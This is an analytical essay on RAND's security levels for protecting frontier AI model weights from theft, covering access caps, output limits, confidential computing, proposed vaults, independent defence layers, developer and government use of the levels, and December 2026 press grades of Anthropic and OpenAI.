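SL3 sets a different cap for each type of access. At most 100 people may run their own code under an output limit, 50 may use the isolated network and 20 may make copies of the weights. RAND doesn't say whether these groups can overlap, so the total could be as high as 170. The cap of 100 also fits poorly with the example of 50 quota accounts. If 100 people each had 1 gigabyte a month, together they could release the useful tenth of a one-terabyte model in one month.

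RAND does not explain how it chose these numbers, but they look like a compromise. Some experts insisted that securing weights required drastically cutting the number of people authorised to access them, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Meeting SL3 would have required a large change in 2024. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access even at the companies he thought took security most seriously.

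The argument for limiting access to a few people is strongest where each of them can take the whole file. Nevo's calculation for 50 trusted employees can be reversed to find how much a developer must trust each person. To have a 95 per cent chance that none of 20 people with full access leaks the weights, a developer has to be about 99.7 per cent confident in each of them. The figure rises to 99.9 per cent for 50 people and 99.98 per cent for 300, and no background check is precise enough to justify confidence at these levels.

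The number of people with access matters less when the interface restricts what each person can take. A hundred researchers who share a server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour could be a smaller risk than one researcher with a full copy on a laptop. RAND thinks better interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. The experts may have disagreed partly because they pictured different kinds of access.

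However, the caps are not practical until the interfaces exist. Nevo accepted that the companies had real reasons to give access to hundreds of people, including those who develop models, build infrastructure or study how models work internally (interpretability research). RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives users full access to the weights, so it satisfies none of the three suggested interfaces. A developer would have to adapt or replace these tools, or move the work into an isolated room whose access list is limited to 50 people.

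## The benchmark systems for SL4 and SL5

At SL3, a developer protects the weights mostly with software, such as a server program that counts how much data each researcher has taken out. An attacker who takes over the server can reset the count. RAND expects OC4 operations to have large numbers of zero-days, so from SL4 upwards it doesn't trust software at security-critical points. It doesn't trust general-purpose hardware at those points either, because an attacker could run their own program on it. The developer therefore has to build the critical limits into physical equipment.

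RAND's overview tables add 41 measures at SL4 and only 17 at SL5, but some of the SL5 measures require equipment that, as far as RAND knew in 2024, nobody had built.

### Isolated storage at SL4

Each copy of the weights sits in what RAND calls a protected setup, which may be one server or a whole data centre. The setup is physically separate from everything else and has only a few defined connections to the outside. If it is a data centre, even the developer's offices count as outside.

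The machines must not share a room with untrusted devices, stand in view of a window or back onto a thin wall with outsiders on the other side. Technicians remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts, and either remove USB ports or fill them with epoxy. Nobody may bring a phone, laptop or memory stick near the machines. Guards and electronic systems monitor every entrance, and even two people acting together cannot enter without someone else's approval. These rules stop only the simplest attempts to pick up a machine's stray signals, and RAND leaves stronger shielding to SL5.

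RAND suspects that no standard cloud service can meet these requirements. A developer that rents its machines needs at least a separate room for its own hardware, and probably a specially negotiated service.

All traffic in and out passes through hardware that cannot run arbitrary code, including any malicious code an attacker sends. RAND suggests field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the owner can reconfigure, or application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), whose circuits are permanent. The chip accepts only requests for the model's answers and perhaps for further training. Permanent circuits make an ASIC safer, but they also prevent the developer from updating it, which is presumably why RAND suggests ASICs only for especially stable interfaces.

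Software still needs protection at SL4. A change to the code that handles the weights has to wait, for example, at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, so an intruder who controls several employees' computers can't push one through overnight. Monitoring logs leave through a data diode, a link whose hardware carries data in only one direction, so an intruder can't erase them afterward. The developer also checks the isolation by planting a program inside the setup that tries to copy itself and contact the internet.

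RAND describes only SL5 as impossible in 2024, but developers probably couldn't have met some of the SL4 requirements then either. SL4 requires a source-code audit of all hardware, and RAND concedes that network cards and AI chips were a "particularly large gap". It also requires a strict review of every application on devices with access. RAND thought the popular machine-learning platforms would fail this review because they depend on so much other code, so the developer would have to secure them at great effort or write its own.

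### A cap that an intruder can't change

At SL4, all continuous connections share one output limit, enforced by hardware such as a cable with limited bandwidth. RAND suggests a limit of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year but says setting the figure accurately will take more research.

For a one-terabyte model, 5 per cent is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. An attacker who controlled every computer in the setup would need 20 years to send out the whole file. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful content is at most a tenth of the file. Stealing a tenth would take two years, twice as long as an OC4 operation lasts. Compressing the whole file by a factor of 16, the low end of what Brown and colleagues achieved, would cut the 20 years to 15 months, and a factor of 100 would cut it to 73 days. The 5 per cent limit therefore gives reasonable protection against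 OC4 unless the most aggressive compression works on frontier models.

The cap is much harder to reconcile with selling access to the model. At the 17 bits per token that Rinberg and colleagues use, 1.6 kilobytes a second allows about 750 tokens a second, enough to serve 15 customers at a time at 50 tokens a second each. Compressing the text would multiply that number several times, but a large developer has far more customers than that.

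RAND allows a developer to have many protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights, but does not specify whether the cap applies to each setup or to all of them together. If it applies to each, a developer could serve 15,000 customers at once from 1,000 setups. But those setups could together release 50 terabytes a year, 50 times the size of the model. An attacker who controlled 20 of them could take a different twentieth of the file from each and have a full copy within a year. If the cap covers all the setups together, the developer can hardly run a public service. A developer could more easily keep to the cap with a model that only its own staff use.

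### Confidential computing and RAND's three conditions

Isolation and output caps do not protect the weights in memory while the model runs, so SL4 adds confidential computing. The model runs in a hardware-protected area called a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), which even the machine's operating system cannot read. Before anyone sends secrets to a TEE, the hardware produces signed evidence of what it is and which software it has loaded, a step called attestation.

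RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing would be a major improvement, which is notable given how much else they disputed about SL4. In mid-2024 the version for AI chips was not ready for production use, so RAND requires it only "when available". Because a TEE can serve many purposes, RAND also set three conditions for using one to protect weights:

- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
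- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the TEE and never leaves it.
- The TEE runs only signed code that reviewers have audited in advance. This code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs nothing except the model's response.

Each condition blocks a different kind of theft. If the TEE did not resist physical attack, a technician in the data centre could steal the weights by attaching probes to the machine. If a copy of the key existed elsewhere, an intruder could steal the encrypted weights and the key separately. The code must be restricted because a TEE shields any program it runs, including one that prints out the weights.

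The conditions describe a TEE that only answers queries. Training a model and studying its internal workings require more than queries, so a developer would have to protect that work in other ways.

### AI chips in 2026

By late 2026, developers could buy much better confidential computing than in 2024. The third generation of NVIDIA's technology covers a whole rack of equipment, the Vera Rubin NVL72, according to the company's *Confidential AI Solutions*. The rack's 72 AI chips, 36 central processors and the links between them form a single protected area. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so data constantly passes over these links. In an earlier multi-chip mode, NVIDIA had removed encryption from the links to improve performance.

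CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that the NVL72 rack would be available from the second half of 2026, and NVIDIA now says it is in full production. The company says it runs at up to 98 per cent of the speed of an unprotected system, depending on the workload. If most customers get close to that, speed is no longer a good reason to leave weights unprotected.

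The new products also help with running models on a customer's premises, which is hard to reconcile with SL3's access rules. NVIDIA has published a design in which the customer owns the machines but the model's developer keeps exclusive control of the weights.

These products still fall short of RAND's conditions. Thiergart and colleagues noted in March 2026 that the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks. This weakens one of NVIDIA's main promises to AI developers, that they don't have to trust the company providing the infrastructure, because that company may own the building and employ the people who can open the rack.

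The decryption key also exists outside the TEE. In a reference design from NVIDIA, an outside service called a key broker releases the key into protected memory once the machine has passed its checks. A broker makes it practical to run one encrypted model on many machines, but gives attackers another target.

Thiergart and colleagues found that Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, relied on the central processor's TEE both to isolate the AI chip's memory and to verify its code. Current products also did not prevent an attacker from combining approved operations to leak data. RAND illustrates the danger with a function that returns one weight at a time, so that each call looks harmless.

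Outsiders also have trouble checking how well the technology works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* had to reconstruct NVIDIA's system, which it describes as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The study tested whether data stayed protected as it moved between the central processor and the AI chip, and reported its security findings to NVIDIA. RAND wants audited hardware at SL4, and a system that independent researchers have to reconstruct is far from that.

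According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's AI chips did not yet support confidential computing, although Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA.

Confidential computing is now available to developers that run their models on recent NVIDIA chips. Turning it on would make it harder for an intruder who has taken over the operating system to steal the weights, but would not by itself meet RAND's SL4 requirement.

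### A security team with a veto

SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people. At least ten must have first-hand experience with hacking groups as capable as a state's, and a significant number must be able to find new zero-days in widely used software. RAND presents the team size as an increase over SL3, but it is one only for companies with fewer than 2,000 employees, because SL3 already requires 5 per cent of staff. Larger companies must still meet the 5 per cent requirement at SL4.

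Giving the team enough authority may be harder than making it large enough. RAND wants it to have "unreasonable" power to refuse compromises, including a veto over product, network and workplace decisions that could weaken security, even when those decisions are commercially important. The company also vets its investors in case one presses it to relax its protections. Staff with direct access to the weights go through a programme comparable to the US military's for people who work with nuclear weapons. Employees have instructions for reporting suspected illegitimate access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior executive may be involved.

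Experts disagreed most about the benefits and drawbacks of measures like these, which they expected to greatly harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

### SL5: an isolated network or a vault

At SL5, every copy of the weights has to be in one of two kinds of place.

The first is a completely isolated network. RAND expects developers to use it for training and for any research that needs direct access to the weights. Data rarely leaves, and only after several people have reviewed and approved the transfer. It travels encrypted on small storage devices that are easy to destroy, such as optical discs. Each device can hold at most a hundredth of the weights, or 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model.

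The second is a vault built for AI models. RAND based the idea on the *hardware security module* (HSM), a device that stores a cryptographic key and uses it on request without releasing it. The vault would hold the weights, answer queries and allow limited further training, but would have no function that outputs the weights. This is stricter than confidential computing at SL4, where only the key has to stay inside the TEE and the encrypted weights can be stored on an ordinary disk. The vault's hardware would enforce the restrictions, so even correctly signed code could not bypass them.

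Staff would load a finished model into vaults inside the isolated network, and vaults would be the only devices allowed to carry weights out. RAND expects every model in regular use to run in vaults, whether the users are the public, the developer's staff or a customer with its own premises.

RAND supports the proposal with the example of root certificate authorities, the organisations that ultimately vouch for the identity of websites. They have to use extremely sensitive keys to provide a large-scale service. But a one-terabyte model is about two billion times the size of a 4,096-bit key, and it has to run on many chips that exchange data at high speed. RAND knew of no existing vault for models and listed several open questions, including how to copy weights from one vault to another and how to stop someone from working out the weights from the results of further training. RAND also wrote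 that it had avoided measures that "require novel research", which is hard to reconcile with these questions.

Like the vault, NVIDIA's protected rack can cover many chips at once. But its owner can choose what software to run on it, whereas RAND proposed a sealed, single-purpose device.

Even a perfect vault would protect a model's weights only from being copied. Someone who can send queries to the model can misuse it without stealing it, just as the DigiNotar attackers could issue false certificates with the company's signing keys without taking the keys. RAND acknowledges this and relies on other measures to limit such misuse.

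For SL5, RAND also asks for security equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of highly classified US intelligence that staff handle in specially built rooms. The government does not have to accredit the site. Several armed guards are on duty at all times, and nobody works with the system alone. Inspectors check the isolated machines, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden devices. Executives and staff with sensitive access get physical protection, which makes them harder to threaten.

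SL5 also has stricter technical rules. The model's response time must not depend on the values of its weights, since an attacker could learn about the weights from small timing differences. Engineers must formally verify the most important hardware by proving mathematically that it meets its specification. If someone loses a key to the weights, neither the key nor the data it protected can be recovered. Staff may not break a security rule to restore a failed service, even if plugging in an outside device would fix it at once.

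### The 50-gigabyte allowance and "Level 6"

RAND's SL5 benchmark allows up to 50 gigabytes a month, or 600 gigabytes a year, to leave the isolated network by all routes combined. For a one-terabyte model, this is 12 times what SL4 allows. The SL4 cap grows with the model while the SL5 cap is fixed, so SL5 is stricter only for models larger than 12 terabytes.

The comparison makes SL5 look weaker than it is. SL4's cap covers traffic that flows continuously without anyone approving each transfer, and it still applies to any continuous connection at SL5. SL5's allowance also covers discs and paper, and several people have to approve everything that leaves. To steal the useful tenth of a one-terabyte model, a thief would have to get ten full discs past the reviewers over two months. However, reviewers can't easily tell what an encrypted or disguised file contains, and 50 gigabytes is a lot to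 check in a month. A limit tied to the size of the model would be safer for small models.

RAND also requires the vault's tamper-proof enclosure to meet "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but FIPS 140-3, a standard for cryptographic modules, has only four levels. RAND may have meant Level 4, the highest. It adds that meeting the standard may not be enough and recommends consulting national security agencies. The mistake therefore probably matters less to a developer that consults those agencies than to one that copies the requirement into a contract.

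### Independent security layers

RAND requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the developer must treat the whole system's security as having failed.

Eight mediocre layers would be a very good defence if they were independent. If an attacker had a 60 per cent chance of defeating any given layer, the chance of defeating all of them would be 36 per cent (0.6²) with the two layers at SL3, 13 per cent (0.6⁴) with the four at SL4, and 1.7 per cent (0.6⁸) with the eight at SL5.

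The result changes if the layers share a weakness. For example, they might all run on the same model of chip, or one administrator might be able to switch them all off. The table shows the attacker's chance of success if such a weakness has some probability of defeating every layer at once and the layers are otherwise independent.

| Chance of a shared weakness | 2 layers (SL3) | 4 layers (SL4) | 8 layers (SL5) |
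|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 37% | 15% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 42% | 22% | 12% |

With a 10 per cent chance that the layers share a weakness, the attacker's chance of success at SL5 is about seven times as high as with full independence, and adding layers can't bring it below 10 per cent. A developer would gain more from finding the shared weakness than from adding a ninth layer. One remedy is to buy from different suppliers, as Thiergart and colleagues require for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, though variety makes a system more complicated and mistakes more likely.

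The calculation also assumes the same attacker throughout, while RAND adds layers because attackers get stronger. An attacker with an 88 per cent chance of defeating each layer is about as likely to get through eight layers as an attacker with a 60 per cent chance is to get through two. Some of the extra layers at SL5 may therefore only make up for OC5 attackers being more skilled. The same applies if AI makes new flaws easier to find. If the chance of defeating each layer rises from 60 to 80 per cent, the chance of defeating all eight rises from 1.7 to 17 per cent.

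RAND doesn't specify which measures count as layers. An output cap can stop someone from sending the weights over a network but not from carrying a disk out of the building. A developer could therefore have eight layers but only two that protect against a particular kind of theft.

### Can anyone reach SL5?

RAND judged in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The obstacle was partly missing technology, above all the vault. A developer with no customers to serve could avoid that problem by keeping its models on an isolated network, but it would still need hardware and software from suppliers vetted by intelligence agencies or someone equally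 well informed.

RAND's experts disagreed not only about the timetable but also about how much protection is necessary and possible. The optimists thought SL3 is enough against every attacker, in which case most of the money spent on SL4 and SL5 would be wasted. The pessimists thought no system can seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, spending on SL5 would also be wasted, and developers should plan for what happens after a theft or not train the most dangerous models.

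There is fairly strong evidence against the optimists. RAND's examples of severe breaches include the US National Security Agency and the CIA, which have much stronger protections than SL3. These breaches are also evidence against SL5, because one of its main requirements is protection equivalent to that for top-secret material. But the secrets in those cases included hacking tools, which take up little space and are needed by many people. Model weights take up more space, and fewer people need direct access to them. A developer can use output caps and vaults to take advantage of these differences, so an agency's failure to keep its tools secret does not show that a developer would fail to protect its weights.

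Pessimists argue that security against states does not exist. A state can try for years, recruit staff, tamper with equipment before delivery and use methods that no outside expert has thought of. The developer also has to keep using the weights it is trying to protect. On this view, any defence strong enough to work would stop the developer from doing business.

One reply is that SL5 claims much less than complete security, since its definition covers only *most* OC5 operations. A system can meet that definition and still fail against an occasional OC5 operation, or against a state that spends $10 billion, ten times OC5's maximum budget. This answers anyone who dismisses SL5 because perfect security is impossible, but it is less reassuring to a developer whose model would do great harm if stolen even once.

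The pessimists also make a practical objection that this reply does not answer, which is that organisations often ask for very high security, refuse the measures it requires, and then adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. RAND's list leaves room for this. One of its SL5 measures is the "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network", and RAND would approve such connections for production-critical uses. A network with approved outside connections is not completely isolated, and a company under commercial pressure could classify many uses as critical.

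SL5 therefore seems possible in principle, at least for a model that few people use, but nobody has shown that a developer could sell access to a model at that level. In February 2026 Anthropic still cited RAND's assessment that SL5 is "currently not possible" as an example of why one company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards alone. Thiergart and colleagues, who aim to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, have not determined whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

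## How developers, governments and assessors use the levels

Since May 2024, developers have used RAND's levels as targets for their own security, and regulators and policy researchers have considered using them as requirements. By December 2026, newspapers were also reporting them as grades. A level works as a target as long as a security team can tell from it which attackers to plan for. Using it as a requirement also takes someone with the power to enforce it, and using it as a grade takes someone who has examined the system closely enough to judge it.

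### Targets in developers' safety policies

Google DeepMind adopted the framework most directly, with numbered levels that follow RAND's goals. Nevo criticised the company for planning only SL2 for models that would bring a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event", in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay for the Washington think tank Institute for Progress. SL2 does not cover criminal gangs or insiders.

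By contrast, the company recommended SL4 for models that can automate machine-learning research. The difference makes some sense if the likely thieves differ, since states compete over AI research, while a would-be mass murderer may have little money or skill. But such a person could also get the model from a gang that sells it or an employee who leaks it, and SL2 isn't meant to stop either.

Anthropic built its own tiers, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its ASL-3 security standard is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, and many of the measures are similar. Plans it published in October 2024 included research tools that give no direct access to the weights, approval by colleagues before anyone gets temporary access, and decoys that look like model weights.

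Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 cover different attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. SL3 also excludes state-compromised insiders, whom RAND's scale puts in OC4 or OC5, but it covers other insiders, including sophisticated ones. ASL-3 may still cover a resentful employee with ordinary skills, but a company could meet it in full and fall short of SL3.

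Anthropic's early policies consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain capability threshold, then the company would introduce stricter safeguards, as Anthropic recalled in February 2026. In the rewrite it published that month, it separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets the two side by side. The parts that bear on theft look like this:

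| What the model can do | Recommendation for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
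| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" | Research projects aimed at unprecedented security, and logs of all critical AI development |

Anthropic's policy names RAND only in the column of recommendations for the industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to those recommendations, because if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has promised to stay in line with the recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Citing the policy as a promise of SL4 is therefore a misreading.

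Even as a recommendation, SL4 looks too low for the last row. Anthropic puts a model in that row if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably involve automation. In its example, the effective computing power behind AI normally grows ninefold in a year, so at double speed it would grow 81-fold. Anthropic wants developers of such models to argue that stealing the model would not help even a team backed by a top-tier state cause a catastrophe. SL4 covers the routine operations of leading states, but a model that could double the speed of AI progress would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation, which only SL5 covers.

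A commenter on *The Checklist*, a LessWrong essay about what succeeding at AI safety will involve, argued that AI systems able to multiply the output of AI research by more than five need at least SL5.

Anthropic's policy bases the necessary security on the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". RAND's framework has no such condition, and it makes Anthropic's choice of SL4 easier to justify. If the most capable states had all joined such a regime, a developer would not have to treat them as threats, and SL4 might be enough. Until then, a developer also has to protect against those states' highest-priority operations, which SL4 does not cover.

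Anthropic sets out its plans for its own security in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and describes the goals in it as public goals, not hard commitments. One goal was to launch security research projects. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had launched them and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones. The roadmap defines security as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of Anthropic's models, which is broader than the scope of RAND's levels.

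OpenAI is one developer that named no level. Nevo wrote in 2025 that the company had committed to no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI could still have had good security, but outsiders can't check what a company later does against a target that names no attacker.

### Requirements in law and policy proposals

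The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The draft of March 2025 set the goal of RAND's SL3, or an equivalent, as the minimum for developers' security. The final version, published that July, doesn't mention SL3. Developers that sign the code now define their own security goal, which has to cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers they expect.

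The European drafters named the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, criminal outsiders and insiders (RAND's OC3 category), but did not cite the level itself. European officials therefore don't have to depend on a list that an American organisation wrote in 2024 and may never update. However, developers' commitments are harder to compare because each developer describes its own security goal. California took a lighter approach in SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights but does not set a level.

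RAND itself studied what a binding American requirement might look like. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found that a working regime needs four things:

- an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run it
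- security requirements
- a way to verify compliance
- a way to enforce it.

When one of these was weak, more companies failed to comply and left gaps in their security. RAND's levels can supply at most the requirements, so a legislature that wrote "SL4" into a law would still have to provide the rest.

Mitch and colleagues compared four ways of organising that work:

| Approach | Who takes part | Who checks | Likely security | Burden on industry |
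|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Government, through inspections and its own test attacks | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the federal government | Outside assessors | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Developers that volunteer | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Medium to low | Low |
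| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | No formal checker | Low | Low |

The researchers rated the approaches using their own judgement, reasoning that a voluntary scheme can't require much because companies can leave it. Only the first approach could require protection against states, and it would need an act of Congress and a new institute in the Department of Commerce. A developer that failed to comply could face escalating penalties and, eventually, an order to suspend operations.

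In their summary, Mitch and colleagues call for "nation-state threat actor protection goals" under this approach without naming SL4 or SL5. Both levels concern states, so a requirement to stop state hackers could mean stopping a routine $10 million operation (SL4) or a $1 billion one (SL5).

Mitch and colleagues think the right approach depends on how much risk decision-makers see in frontier AI. Government-led regimes and strict standards may be justified if decision-makers believe it could eventually cause catastrophic harm to society, while a more moderate view of the risk may justify voluntary schemes. RAND left this judgement open in 2024 when it declined to assign levels to models.

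### A national sprint to SL5

In his 2025 essay, Nevo more ambitiously proposed that the US government pay for much of the technology that SL5 needs. He argued that companies would not pay for it alone because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised model, and because those that spend heavily on security lose ground to competitors that don't.

The White House would coordinate the programme over two to three years. It has five parts:

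- *Software.* The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop ways to rewrite insecure code automatically and to prove that programs meet their specifications.
- *Hardware.* The government would share some of its technology for making equipment tamper-resistant and suppressing stray signals. It would also map the supply chain for AI components.
- *Staff.* Federal agencies would help companies screen employees, which may require changes to employment law.
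- *Buildings.* After a feasibility study and small pilot sites, the government would build full-scale SL5 data centres.
- *Operations.* Intelligence agencies would warn companies of threats and attack important AI systems every quarter to test them.

Nevo wants the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to use their secret zero-days in the test attacks, together with physical break-ins, deception and employee credentials. Private red teams usually have no stock of secret zero-days, so companies can't run equivalent tests themselves. Withstanding the agencies' attacks would be much better evidence that a system can stop a state than any commercial test could provide.

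The data centres are the most expensive part. Nevo estimated that they would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it runs the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Even at $20 billion, they would cost 20 times the largest budget RAND assumes for an OC5 operation, but they would also do useful computing and could protect many models for years.

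Nevo argues mainly for what he calls optionality, meaning that the United States should develop the tools for SL5 now so that it can use them quickly if AI becomes critical to national security. It doesn't have to decide today which models need them, and preparing the tools doesn't in itself slow down AI development. The argument is persuasive for technology that takes years to design, such as tamper-resistant hardware, because a government can't make up those years in an emergency.

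The argument is weaker for a model that has already been trained. Nevo suggests that the pilot sites, which would run models but not train them, could serve as emergency shelters for a model that turns out to be critical. By then its weights would have spent months on less secure systems, and moving them would not secure a copy that someone had already taken. To protect such a model from the start, a developer would have to train it in a secure facility before knowing how capable it would be. That would bring back the loss of speed and convenience that comes with SL5.

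SL5 as defined in 2024 concerned only theft, but Nevo's programme would also protect AI systems from malicious modification and sabotage. A government that adopted his proposal would need to define what SL5 means for these other threats, since a model whose weights are secure against theft may still have been tampered with during training.

### Why RAND's scale spread

Some reasons for the scale's success are documented. RAND's drafts were available early enough for Anthropic to borrow from them in 2023, and RAND had interviewed the companies' security staff, who would later use the framework. RAND's researchers also kept working on the subject after 2024. Nevo advised Mitch and colleagues on their study, and Henry Bradley co-wrote both that study and the original framework.

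Two features may have encouraged people to use the levels, though these explanations are inferences, as is any judgement of how much each feature helped. First, the labels are short. A policy writer can fit "SL4" into one cell of a table, but not 38 attack vectors and 167 measures. Second, the levels refer to adversaries that policymakers already worry about. An official who has never heard of a side-channel attack can still decide whether a model should be safe from criminal gangs or from foreign intelligence services. NIST's Tiers don't offer that choice because they describe how rigorously an organisation manages risk.

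The framework's descriptions of attackers may stay in use longer than the numbers RAND gave them. The final EU code and the summary by Mitch and colleagues both describe the attackers a developer should stop, but neither uses those numbers.

The framework's looseness probably also encouraged companies to cite it. A company can say its security is "generally aligned with" or "roughly in line with" a level and get the benefit of a recognised label without committing to every item on RAND's list. A stricter standard might have been more useful to regulators, but fewer companies would have cited it voluntarily.

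### The grades of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions.

Anthropic disputed the Financial Times's description of the assessments, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The company said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. If RAND did carry them out, it has graded companies on a scale that it said in 2024 was not meant to be used as a standard.

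The lack of access is a serious objection, but it weakens a finding of "at" SL3 more than one of "just below". Much of what SL3 requires can't be seen from outside, including how many people can read the weights and whether two people approve every change to sensitive code. An assessor without access can therefore hardly establish that a company meets SL3. Finding that a company falls short is easier, because one well-documented gap may be enough, and a former employee or the company itself might disclose it.

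Faisal writes that Anthropic, in an August 2026 risk report, described sophisticated insiders and state attackers using new chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer met the necessary bar. Excluding zero-day attacks by states rules out SL4, whose attackers are expected to have many zero-days. Anthropic and its assessors therefore seem to agree that it is not reliably protected against states. They dispute how close it is to SL3, and the exclusion of sophisticated insiders is more relevant to that question.

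Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect their systems, told the Financial Times that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She thought that to improve, they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and should "frankly be required" to.

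*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, gave an earlier and slightly higher public estimate, rating the security of frontier AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. The estimates are close, but they probably aren't independent, because the people who study the security of these few companies read the same documents and talk to many of the same insiders. On this evidence, it is likely that neither company could reliably stop a leading state, but much less certain which side of SL3 each company is on.

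### What a single number leaves out

Within two days, news coverage was presenting the two companies' grade as a failed test, although RAND's levels only roughly describe which attackers a system can probably stop. Reuters called the levels a "widely accepted set of standards". The summary above Mehta's article places both companies below the "required" Level 3 standard, but the article itself places them at or below Level 3. No law or code discussed above requires either company to meet SL3, and the EU's drafters had removed it from theirs.

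Faisal's plain-language summary introduced another error by describing the companies' security as "enough to stop cybercriminals", which is roughly what SL3 means for outsiders. A company just below SL3 has, by definition, not shown that it can stop OC3 attackers, who include ordinary employees as well as gangs. A reader could easily have concluded that only governments posed a danger, but the most plausible reason for missing SL3 is inadequate protection against the company's own staff.

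RAND also never defined "just below". It could describe a company that installs critical updates in three days when the benchmark is two, or one that has no good defence against a dishonest engineer. A security team needs to know which before fixing anything, as does a legislator deciding whether to intervene.

A grade for weight security also doesn't cover everything that can go wrong with a model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, on the day Anthropic released the model to a limited group. Using a model doesn't require copying its weights, so a company could suffer such a breach at any RAND level. The levels also don't cover theft of other information about a company's technology, as reportedly happened in a 2023 incident the essay also describes, when a hacker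 got into OpenAI's internal messaging system.

Under Anthropic's own recommendations, SL3 would be one level too low for a model that can replace scarce weapons experts or automate top-level research. The Financial Times gave each company a single grade, but a company may have dozens of models that need very different levels of protection.

Assessors who grade companies without access to their systems may also reward them for disclosing less. When Anthropic publishes which attackers its safeguards don't cover, it helps customers and governments judge the risk, but it also gives assessors a reason to lower its grade. A company that publishes nothing about its insiders gives assessors less to mark down. Inspectors with access to both companies' systems would remove most of that advantage, because they could base grades on what they found rather than on what each company disclosed.

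## Standards and scales built on the framework

Two works from 2026 build on RAND's framework. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March, turns the highest level into requirements for buildings, chips and staff. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published at RAND on 20 July, applies all five levels to know-how instead of weights.

### A draft standard for the highest level

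The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. In a talk that May, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said the group had about 40 people and that she co-led it with Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology. By March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues reported 100 people on the technical side alone, including security engineers from leading AI developers. They thank OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, but note that this does not imply endorsement of the contents.

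A later text describes SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations" by the most capable institutions. RAND's definition covered only "most" such operations, so the new wording is stricter if read literally. The change may be an unintended result of paraphrasing, since the later text credits the term to RAND.

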